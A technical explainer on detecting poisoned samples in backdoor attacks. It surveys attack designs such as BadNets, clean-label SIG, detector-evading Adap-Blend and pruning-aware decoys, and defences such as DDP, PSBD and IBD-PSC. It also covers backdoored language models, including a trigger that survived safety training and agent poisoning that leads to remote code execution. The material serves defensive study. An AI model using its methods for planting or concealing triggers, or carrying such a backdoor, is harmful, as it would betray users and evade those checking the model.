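# Detecting Poisoned Training Samples in Mixed Batches

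## What is a poisoned sample, and why is a mixed batch hard to clean?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training set to change how the trained model behaves. In the most studied form, the attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, but behave normally on ordinary inputs. A poisoned sample is either a training example that carries the attacker's alteration or a triggered input that reaches the model after training. All other samples are clean. A mixed batch contains both poisoned and clean samples in unknown proportion, and a detector tries to pick out the poisoned ones.

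*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) dates the first backdoor attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018, and reviews 183 defences proposed since. Some of these defences repair a model or assess it as a whole. Detectors of poisoned samples have a narrower task, and most look for backdoors.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels. It doesn't specify which features of a picture the network should use, so the network can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the label.

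Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg exploited this with traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their attacker takes some pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The network still learns from the clean stop signs in the training set to link the shape and lettering with "stop". Only the yellow square can account for the changed labels, so the network learns to let it override the shape and lettering. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. In the results they released with their code, from a slightly different set-up, the backdoored network scored 86.8% on clean stop signs, compared with 89.1% for a network without the backdoor. It classified 90.9% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs.

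The attacker in that work trains the whole model on the victim's behalf. Detection research usually assumes a weaker attacker. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious data contributor who can change the images they supply and, where the attack requires it, the labels, but has no influence over the training.

Text poisoning works the same way, except that the "label" is the response the model is trained to produce. The attacker puts a trigger phrase into a prompt and pairs it with the response they want. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, and several kinds of later safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

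Such attacks have become a practical worry because language models now work as coding agents, which write programs and run them on their users' machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. A company that fine-tunes an agent on outside data therefore has a reason to inspect the data first. The attacker may also poison the far larger body of text used earlier, in pretraining, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

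### Attacks with false labels and with correct ones

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. This makes the backdoor easy for the model to learn, but a person looking through the data may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct and alters only images that already belong to the target class, which is the class they want the model to assign to triggered inputs.

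Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) showed in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels. They added a faint brightness ramp to some of the handwritten digits of one class and, in another test, faint sinusoidal stripes to traffic signs. Because the labels are still correct, the network can learn them from the ordinary content of the images and relies less on the trigger, so the attacker must alter many more images than in an attack that changes labels. With the digit 4 as target, altering 20% of the class gave an attack success rate of 23%, and altering 40% gave 69%. A stronger ramp at test time raised these rates to 44% and 92%. For attacks that change labels, the paper cites a requirement of 1% to 4% corrupted samples.

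These percentages need to be labelled as shares of the whole dataset or of one class. A clean-label attack poisons only one class, so 30% of one digit class is about 3% of a ten-class dataset. Yang and colleagues therefore report both rates. Their clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, poison 1% of the dataset, or 10% of the target class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 10% of the target class is 0.1% of the dataset.

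Seven attacks recur in the tests of detectors, and all but SIG change labels:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image.
- Blended mixes a fixed pattern faintly into the whole image.
- SIG adds sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, so that the trigger is a distortion and not an added object.
- SSBA hides a different, invisible pattern in each image by steganography, the technique of concealing a message inside a picture.
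- TaCT ties the trigger to a chosen source class, so that it works on images of that class and not on others.
- Adap-Blend, designed against detectors, uses a weaker blended trigger in training than at test time, so that poisoned samples stand out less inside the network.

WaNet, TaCT and Adap-Blend also use cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger or a variant of it but keep their correct labels. These stop the network from associating every trace of the trigger with the target class, and they reduce the contrast that many detectors rely on. Yang and colleagues count cover samples separately from poisoned ones, so their WaNet test on CIFAR-10 has 5% poisoned samples and another 10% cover samples. Clean-label attacks get less attention than they deserve. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

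Poisoning can also aim simply to lower a model's overall accuracy. Gu and colleagues point out that a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training, would reveal this kind of attack. A backdoor passes that check. But the samples that cause a general loss of accuracy need not share a trigger or a target class. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, describe backdoor samples as special outliers because they induce a specific behaviour in the model, and detectors search for signs of that behaviour. Good results against backdoors are therefore weak evidence that a detector can find samples meant only to lower accuracy.

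### The networks in which detectors look for traces

Most detectors use signals from a trained network, so the network's design may affect what they find. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across the previous layer's output. ResNet includes shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. A language model, now usually also a transformer, predicts text piece by piece and has no fixed list of classes from which an attacker could choose a target.

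### How to score an attack and a detector

An attacker wants the model to score high on two measures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, written Pr[f(x) = y] for a model f and an input x with true label y. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, written Pr[f(T(x)) = t], where T adds the trigger and t is the target class. The notation is slightly simplified from *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

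A detector's true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% would flag 475 of the poisoned images and miss 25. It would also flag 2,475 clean images, so about five in six of the discarded images would be clean.

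Those 25 may matter, since they are 0.05% of the original set, and Pan and colleagues tested attacks at that rate. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, warn that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on supposedly clean samples if even a very small percentage of them are poisoned. Removing images at random does not help either. When Yang and colleagues randomly removed as many images from each CIFAR-10 class as their detector had flagged, then retrained the model, the ASR still averaged 94%.

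Many detectors give each sample a score, and the defender has to choose a threshold for flagging samples. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still filter poorly. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of the clean samples will then catch only half of the poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-10 example, the detector would catch 250 poisoned images and flag 495 clean ones.

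Clean samples vary, which makes them harder to tell apart from poisoned ones. A class of dog images contains odd breeds, bad lighting and strange angles, and Yang and colleagues note that such legitimate variation can hide the signs of poisoning. A detector that flags whatever is unusual for its class may discard a clean image of a rare breed and keep a poisoned image.

### Three meanings of "batch"

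"Batch" can refer to three different collections of data. The defender has access to different things in each case, so a method that suits one may be useless for another.

A mini-batch is the small random set of samples, often 128, used to adjust a network's weights once during training. A defender who works at this level controls the training, sees the labels as supplied, and can watch how the network responds to each sample as its weights change, but does not yet have a finished model. Some methods also require a clean reference set, a small collection of samples known to be clean, which they feed into the training alongside the suspect data. About a third of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed operate during training.

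A batch may also be a delivery of data from one contributor. The defender then has the samples and normally their labels, which may be false, and can train a network on the delivery just to inspect it. Yang and colleagues let the defender choose any architecture and training method, but the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether any samples are poisoned. The defender also has 30 clean reference images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. The reference set for Pan and colleagues' detector needs no labels. Pan and colleagues also consider unlabeled training data, from which a network first learns general features by itself. Methods that compare a sample with its class need adapting for such data.

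A delivery can have a far higher poisoning rate than the dataset it joins. If one contributor supplies 2% of a dataset and poisons 1% of the whole dataset, half of that contributor's delivery is poisoned. A detector that searches for a small, unusual minority would work better on the merged dataset than on the delivery alone.

Finally, a batch can be a group of inputs to a deployed model. Guan and colleagues study a defender who has the trained model and 100 user-submitted images, 10 of which contain the trigger. The defender has no training data, no clean reference set and no control over the original training. The images are unlabeled, so the defender must use the model's predictions instead. A detector therefore cannot look for the mismatches between images and supplied labels that dirty-label attacks leave in training data.

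### How many poisoned samples does a batch hold?

When the defender draws n samples at random from a large set with poisoning rate p, the chance that exactly k are poisoned is C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For k = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A mini-batch of 128 gives these values:

| Poisoning rate | Average number poisoned | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
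|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 28% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 88% | 11% | 0.7% |

So a detector that always flags a fixed number of samples per mini-batch will make mistakes, however well it ranks them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a detector with a perfect ranking that flags the top sample of each mini-batch is wrong 28% of the time, because those mini-batches contain no poisoned samples. It also finds only 57% of the poisoned samples in one pass through the data, because it misses the extras when a mini-batch contains more than one. Flagging the top two raises the share found to 85%, but 45% of the flags are then wrong. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 88% of flags are wrong with just one flag per mini-batch.

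The same difficulty affects inputs to a deployed model. Guan and colleagues flag the six highest-scoring images in each batch of 100 with their own detector, DDP, and the top ten with an older one, TeCo. With ten poisoned images in the batch, DDP's six flags can catch at most 60% of them. That is acceptable for finding examples of the trigger to use in repairing the model, which is their purpose, but blocking every poisoned input would need another rule. If the batch held only five poisoned images, at least one of the six flagged images would be clean.

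Flagging every sample whose score passes a threshold avoids the fixed count, so it is possible to flag none. Yang and colleagues derive the threshold from the scores of their clean reference images. Pan and colleagues fit it to the data at hand. They argue that defenders can rarely estimate the poisoning rate well, and that a wrong estimate seriously harms detection because poisoned and clean scores often overlap.

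Low poisoning rates also make evaluation harder. At a rate of 1%, 37% of batches of 100 inputs contain no poisoned sample, so they have no TPR. An average of TPRs over batches leaves these out, even though every flag in them is a mistake. Pooling batches helps with both evaluation and detection. Guan and colleagues respond to such sparse attacks by combining 20 batches, which gives 2,000 inputs with 20 poisoned ones on average.

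## How can pruning a network show which samples are poisoned?

Pruning means switching off chosen neurons in a trained network. Engineers mostly use it to make networks smaller so they need less compute, since a network can often lose many neurons with little loss of accuracy. Those spare neurons can also hold a backdoor. If the backdoor uses its own neurons, pruning them should change the model's predictions on poisoned samples and leave most other predictions unchanged. A detector can therefore look for samples whose predictions change after pruning.

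### Neurons that clean inputs leave quiet

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron dormant when that number is zero. Gu and colleagues had already noticed that triggered inputs activate some neurons that stay dormant on clean ones. Liu and colleagues found the same in a face-recognition network triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses and in a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by a noise pattern.

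They built a defence on this. The defender runs clean samples through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes neurons from the least active upwards until clean accuracy falls too far. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the ASR while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning starts to remove neurons needed to process clean inputs. When the defender stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The full method, fine-pruning, also retrains the pruned network briefly on clean data, which lowered the ASR further to 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs.

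Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor doesn't need separate neurons. Their "pruning-aware" attacker, who controls the training, prunes a clean network, trains what remains on poisoned data, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys that stay dormant on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only decoys. In the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor failed. A backdoor can also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a shared neuron fires.

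Even against ordinary attacks, the results vary widely. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tried fine-pruning on a ResNet-18 with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. It cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 5% and that of the striped SIG trigger from 94% to 0.3%, but that of Blended only from 100% to 65%. Guan and colleagues, using a similar network, found that the ASR of SIG rose from 91% to 95%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the amount of clean data, so the gap has no single obvious cause. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) reports that pruning failed to remove the backdoor at all in networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic.

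These failures may have more to do with how the backdoor neurons are found than with whether they exist. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) trains a backdoored model to fail on a few clean images, then restores its accuracy by adjusting whole filters. The recovery reuses neurons that had served the backdoor, which exposes the filters they belong to. In one BadNets model, removing 41 neurons cut the ASR from 100% to 0.2%. So a small set of backdoor neurons can exist, but low average activation on clean inputs is an unreliable way to find it.

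For language models, the evidence is weaker. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned backdoored language models in five ways and measured both the ASR and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One group of backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate pieces of text to each other, cut their ASR from about 21% to about 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Another group made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. Removing half of the heads or layers cut that ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in MMLU. When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90%, the MMLU score fell to chance but the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. Some of that rise might come from a judge model classifying broken text as negative. Still, the rise is hard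 to explain if the backdoor occupies a few neurons of its own.

### How DDP scores a sample

Fine-pruning starts from clean samples and removes the neurons they leave quiet. Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, the conference version of their 2023 paper, start from a suspect sample and remove the neurons it activates most. Their detector, Detection During Pruning (DDP), therefore needs no clean reference set. It works on unlabelled inputs to a finished model:

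1. Run the whole batch through the model and record the predicted class of every input.
2. Take one input and rank the neurons by how strongly it activates them.
3. Prune the most active neurons that also pass a second test, described below. Stop early if the model's accuracy drops below a threshold.
4. Run the whole batch through the pruned model and count the predictions that have changed.
5. Restore the neurons and repeat with the next input.

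A poisoned input activates the backdoor neurons, so pruning guided by it should disable the backdoor. Other inputs in the batch with the same trigger are then likely to lose their target-class predictions. Pruning guided by a clean input also damages the network somewhat, but it leaves the backdoor working, so the poisoned inputs keep their predictions.

The prediction change score, or PCS, measures this. For a batch of n inputs, the score of input j is

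PCS(j) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ≠ ŷᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the original prediction for input i and ŷᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the prediction after pruning guided by j. The bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. In the 2023 version, Guan and colleagues used the raw count, which ranks the inputs in the same order.

The stopping rule keeps a generally broken model from inflating the score, but Guan and colleagues don't give the accuracy threshold. If they measure accuracy on the batch itself, using the original predictions as labels, it equals 1 − PCS. Always pruning until accuracy reached the threshold would then give all inputs nearly the same score. The score can separate them only if pruning usually ends earlier, for instance after a fixed number of neurons.

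### The Shapley value test

The neurons most active for a single guiding input may include some that detect the trigger, but also many that detect fur or sky. Guan and colleagues therefore also use Shapley values to measure each neuron's importance to the whole batch. They prune only neurons that are among the k most active for the guiding input and among the l with the lowest Shapley values.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's result among the players. Here the players are neurons, and the result V(S) is the model's accuracy when only the neurons in the set S are on. Suppose the defender switches neurons off one at a time in a random order π, and let S be the set still on just after neuron i goes. The Shapley value of neuron i is the average loss it causes, over all possible orders:

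φᵢ = E_π[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

A hypothetical example with two neurons shows why the order of switching them off matters. Suppose both detect the same feature, and accuracy is 90% if at least one is on and 10% if neither is. Switching off either one alone doesn't lower accuracy, so testing one neuron at a time would make both seem useless. But switching off the remaining neuron lowers accuracy by 80 points. Each neuron goes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of 0 and 80, or 40 points.

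Exact calculation is infeasible for a real network. By Wu and Wang's count, a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, so the number of possible subsets has more than 1,400 digits. Guan and colleagues instead use a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over randomly drawn orders. For each order, they switch neurons off in turn and record each change in V. Once a fairly small number of neurons are off, the model's performance is close to zero and switching off more hardly matters, so they stop and draw another order. They find 40 rounds accurate enough for locating poisoned neurons. However, because they stop early, they measure a neuron only in the rounds where it comes early in the order. If each round ended after a tenth of the neurons, 40 rounds would give about four measurements per neuron on average.

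The test may also be less reliable when many inputs are poisoned. Since the model's own predictions serve as labels, a neuron that sends poisoned inputs to the target class counts as useful. If 10 of 100 inputs are poisoned, the neuron can add at most about 10 percentage points to accuracy measured this way. If 50 are poisoned, it could add up to 50 points, and its high Shapley value might then keep it from being pruned. Guan and colleagues tested batches with up to 20% poisoned inputs, so their results don't show what happens when most of a batch is poisoned.

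### Why the score depends on the rest of the batch

Suppose a batch has 90 clean and 10 poisoned inputs, and any round of pruning changes 9 of the clean predictions. Pruning guided by a clean input changes only those 9, so the input's score is 9/100 = 0.09. Pruning guided by a poisoned input also disables the backdoor, which changes the 10 poisoned predictions too. That input's score is 19/100 = 0.19, more than twice as high.

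Suppose the batch holds 99 clean inputs and one poisoned input, and pruning again changes 9 clean predictions. A clean input still scores 0.09. The poisoned input scores 0.10, because the only triggered prediction that can change is its own.

In practice the number of changed clean predictions would vary from one guiding input to the next. If it followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the same trigger, model and pruning would give an AUC of about 0.99 (nearly perfect) with ten poisoned inputs and about 0.59 (little better than guessing) with one.

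DDP is in effect a group test, in which poisoned inputs help expose one another. It reveals little about an input that arrives alone. Two backdoors in one batch would also weaken the signal if they used different neurons, since pruning guided by one trigger would leave the other working. If an attacker sends triggered inputs one at a time, hours apart, DDP has very little to compare unless the defender stores inputs and scores them together.

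DDP also flags a fixed quota of six inputs, even if none are poisoned. In a clean batch of 100, all six flags would be wrong, giving an FPR of 6%. The score doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

### What repair reveals about detection

To repair the model, Guan and colleagues estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predicted classes of the six flagged inputs. They also estimate each neuron's contribution to accuracy on the whole batch, this time averaging absolute changes so that gains and losses don't cancel. They then prune the neurons that contribute a lot to the flagged predictions but little to batch accuracy. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%.

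The batches in these tests were much more heavily poisoned than the training data. For most of the CIFAR-10 attacks, Guan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set, while 10% of the inputs in the standard batch carried the trigger. They varied the size and poisoning rate of the batch on a VGG network, which before repair had an average clean accuracy of 89.9% and an average ASR of 85.4%:

| Batch size | Batch poisoning rate | Poisoned inputs | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
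|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 86.9% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 87.0% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 87.6% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 87.7% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 87.9% | 2.1% |

The averages barely change. The highest single figure is an ASR of 6.0%, for the Blended attack at a batch rate of 5%. But every batch held at least five poisoned inputs, so these tests don't cover the lower counts at which the signal should fade.

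In a separate test on 20 pooled batches with a 1% poisoning rate, Guan and colleagues combined DDP with TeCo, which checks how consistently a model's predictions withstand different image corruptions. Repair lowered the ResNet's average attack success rate to 5.7%, but clean accuracy fell by nearly eight points to 84.5%, compared with a drop of under three points in the standard test.

Pooling helps by supplying more poisoned inputs, but it also adds clean ones. In the invented example, the ten poisoned inputs in a batch of 100 raised the count by more than three standard deviations. With 20 poisoned inputs among 2,000, pruning would change about 198 clean predictions. If those changes were independent, their standard deviation would be about 13, so the extra 20 changes would be only 1.5 standard deviations and the AUC would be about 0.86. Real changes share a cause, the pruned neurons, so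 the noise would probably be worse. This may be why Guan and colleagues added a second detector. They don't report the result for DDP alone, so its contribution is unknown.

One experiment tested whether the repair stage needs a detector. Replacing the inputs flagged by DDP with randomly chosen ones raised the average ASR after repair on the ResNet from 2.3% to 65.2% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. This is the best evidence that DDP finds poisoned inputs. Six inputs drawn at random from the standard batch would include at least one poisoned input only 48% of the time.

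The evidence varies by attack. With random inputs, the ASR of BadNets still fell from 90% to 11%, and that of SSBA from 73% to 8%, so successful repair after DDP is only weak evidence about detection for those two attacks. It is much stronger evidence for Blended and for IAB, an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, because random inputs left their ASR at about 93%.

Another comparison kept DDP's six inputs but located the backdoor neurons by their activation instead of their Shapley values. After repair, the ASR averaged 16.4% overall and was 51.5% for BadNets. Activation is evidently a crude guide even when averaged over six suspect inputs, and DDP's own scoring ranks neurons by their activation on just one input.

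Guan and colleagues call DDP accurate but report no TPR, FPR or AUC for it, so it is unclear how many of the six flagged inputs were poisoned. They do give an AUC of about 0.5 for TeCo on VGG. The supplement adds only more repair results, with average ASRs of 1.9% on CIFAR-100 and 3.5% with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Guan and colleagues designed the repair stage to tolerate some clean inputs among the flagged ones, so it can reach a low ASR without a perfect selection. The experiments therefore don't establish what share of triggered inputs DDP catches.

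### If DDP scored training data

To clean a training set with DDP, a defender would first have to train a network on the suspect data, and the network would learn the backdoor. The defender would also have the supplied labels, which DDP's usual inputs lack and which might help against a dirty-label attack. If a stop sign carries the trigger and the label "speed limit", the model should classify it as a stop sign after successful pruning, so the prediction would change and contradict the label.

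Clean-label attacks differ because the poisoned training images really belong to the target class. If pruning removes the backdoor and the model relies on an image's ordinary content, it will still tend to predict that class. When the prediction stays the same, the extra term in the prediction change score disappears. The good repair results against SIG don't resolve this problem, because Guan and colleagues' triggered test inputs come from other classes, so their predictions can change back.

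Low poisoning rates would be the normal case. At 1%, a typical batch of 100 would resemble the invented one with scores of 0.10 and 0.09. Larger batches require more computation because DDP runs the whole batch through a differently pruned network for each sample it scores. A batch of n samples therefore needs about n² predictions, or 10,000 for a batch of 100. Scoring the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as one batch would take 2.5 billion predictions. Scoring them in batches of 100 would take only five million, but the signal would again be weak.

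The network has also fitted its training images closely, so pruning might change fewer predictions on clean images, which would reduce the noise. But it might also change fewer predictions on poisoned images. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger, and Guan and colleagues did not run one on training data.

### Other ways to use pruning

A defender who has a repaired model could use a simpler rule, running each new input through both the original and repaired networks and flagging it if the predictions differ. This would work without other poisoned inputs in the same batch. Guan and colleagues don't test the rule, but their averages for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 put rough limits on its accuracy. The ASR fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, so the predictions for at least 86% of triggered inputs must have changed. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, so at least 2.6% of clean predictions changed.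 At most 18% could have changed, which is the sum of the two models' error rates, because the predictions agree whenever both models are right. Among 1,000 inputs with 100 poisoned, the rule would flag at least 86 poisoned inputs and between 24 and 162 clean ones.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) builds a detector on this kind of comparison. It adds a layer that filters out backdoor features and leaves the existing neurons in place. The detector flags an input as poisoned if activating the layer changes the predicted class. Like DDP, it checks inputs to a finished model, but it doesn't need repeated queries. Its accuracy depends on how well the layer separates backdoor features from other features.

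Li and colleagues report that the model they obtain halfway through their pruning method can also help to detect poisoned samples. This model has largely lost the ability to recognise clean images but still responds to the trigger. They need about 1% of the training data as a clean reference set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.

Much of the work on pruning aims to repair the network, not to identify poisoned samples. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) describes a method that removes about 1% of an image network's neurons. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) removed attention heads from language models in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* and found that the best way to choose the heads depends on whether the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style.

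DDP assumes that the model has a backdoor, and pruning can also help to check this. Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, pruned each of about 2,100 image models in several ways and measured its accuracy on clean images afterward. A linear formula based on those measurements classified the models as clean or backdoored with 70% accuracy on one collection and 82% on another, where guessing would give 50%. A defender who relied on this check would still run DDP on many clean models and skip it on many backdoored ones.

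In the closest later method for training data, Li, Chen and colleagues switch neurons off at random, a technique called dropout, instead of targeting specific ones. They then look for samples whose predictions shift unusually little.

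## What do other disturbances of the network or the input reveal?

In DDP, a high count of changed predictions marks a sample as poisoned, whereas PSBD, the dropout method, treats a changed prediction as a sign that the sample is clean. Other detectors that disturb the network or the image also differ in which sign they use. These approaches can all be valid, because a backdoor withstands some disturbances better than ordinary image recognition does, and others worse.

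### Switching off random neurons

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed for training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then runs each training image through it several times with dropout in certain layers.

They first measured how much the network's confidence varied between runs, expecting the least variation on poisoned images because a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary content. This held for BadNets, but with WaNet and Adap-Blend, confidence sometimes varied at least as much on poisoned images as on clean ones. Changes in the predicted class separated the two groups better. In CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor, a suitable dropout rate changed about 80% of predictions on clean images and almost none on poisoned ones. Nearly all the changed predictions on clean images moved to the target class.

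Li and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias". Training on the trigger builds strong paths through the network to the target class. When dropout removes the details that identify a horse, those paths determine the prediction. A poisoned image is already classified as the target class, so its prediction doesn't change. As evidence, they show that the last-layer features of a clean image and its triggered copy differ greatly in the full network but become almost identical under dropout.

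Some clean images keep their class while the network's confidence drops, so the detector scores confidence. The prediction shift uncertainty is

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) · Σᵢ P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x),

where c is the class that the full network predicts for x, P_c(x) is the probability it gives that class, and P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the probability in the i-th of k dropout runs. If the probability falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.20, the PSU is 0.79. If it falls only to 0.97, the PSU is 0.02, and the image is probably poisoned.

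The dropout rate must be high enough to change predictions on clean images but low enough to leave those on poisoned images intact. The defender has no known poisoned images to tune it on, so Li and colleagues use an unlabelled clean reference set, 5% of the size of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). They choose a rate that changes about 80% of predictions on the reference images and maximizes the gap between that share and the share for the whole training set. Predictions on poisoned images change less often under dropout, so these images lower the training set's share and widen the gap. The detector then flags every training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the reference images' PSU.

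The averages over seven attacks on a ResNet-18 were as follows. Adap-Blend had a poisoning rate of only 1% or 2% throughout.

| Dataset | TPR / FPR at 10% poisoning | TPR / FPR at 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 97.3% / 15.2% |
| GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) | 95.5% / 19.2% | 93.7% / 18.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 92.9% / 12.1% | 93.9% / 12.6% |

The threshold makes a high FPR likely, since a quarter of the reference images fall below it by definition. The measured rates are lower than that, perhaps because the network is more confident about images it was trained on, so its confidence can drop further. Even so, with 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a TPR of 99.4% and an FPR of 13.6% would mean discarding about 6,100 clean images to remove 4,970 poisoned ones.

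Many of the false positives may be clean images of the target class. If dropout pushes all predictions towards that class, these images should keep their predictions too. Li and colleagues don't report an FPR for the target class alone. It makes up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, so most of its clean images could be wrongly flagged even with an overall FPR of 13.6%.

Clean-label attacks are another weak point of PSBD. Li and colleagues reported a TPR of 99.2% against one such attack on CIFAR-10, but at a 10% poisoning rate, which means poisoning all 5,000 images in the target class. At a 1% rate, Yang and colleagues measured a TPR of 2.6% for PSBD against the clean-label attack SIG. Li and colleagues list the lack of theory and of tests on vision transformers as limitations, though they saw the same shift in predictions on a VGG network.

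### Scaling up the network's parameters

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the network's signals instead of removing them. It checks inputs to a finished model and builds on SCALE-UP, which multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if its predicted class stays the same. But pixel values cannot exceed 255, so multiplication can hide a white trigger by turning the area around it white. A clean image in pure black and white, meanwhile, barely changes and may be wrongly flagged. IBD-PSC scales the network's parameters instead, which have no such limit.

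IBD-PSC scales the batch normalization layers. Such a layer standardizes each incoming value a, using a mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs γ · (a − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are numbers learned in training. The detector multiplies γ and β by 1.5, which enlarges the features passed to later layers. It works in three steps:

1. Amplify the last batch normalization layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a clean reference set of 100 labelled images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
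2. Make five copies of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Run the suspect input through all five and average the probabilities they give to the class that the original network predicted. Flag the input if the average exceeds 0.9.

The average is the parameter-oriented scaling consistency:

PSC(x) = (1/5) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)_y′, for i from k to k + 4,

where Fᵢ is the copy with i amplified layers and y′ is the original prediction. A high score marks a poisoned input.

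IBD-PSC's average AUC over seven attacks was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on GTSRB and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also raised few false alarms on models without a backdoor, with an FPR of 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 7% on GTSRB.

Hou and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that the features of each class follow a bell curve, and derive that the target class of a backdoored network has the widest curve. A point far from all the centres is most likely to belong to the widest curve, so the network assigns an image to the target class when its features are large enough. Enlarging the features enough therefore changes the network's predictions for clean images of other classes but not for poisoned images.

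By the same reasoning, clean images of the target class should also keep their predicted class, so the detector should flag them. Mostly this didn't happen. Amplification moved many of them to classes that are hard to recognize, such as cats, a result Hou and colleagues call unexpected. The theory doesn't explain why the detector usually passes these images, and with some attacks it does flag them. Against WaNet, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of the clean images in the target class, compared with 8% in the other classes. Against Blended, the figures were 18% and 3%. A firewall built this way could block most legitimate inputs of one class and still have excellent average scores.

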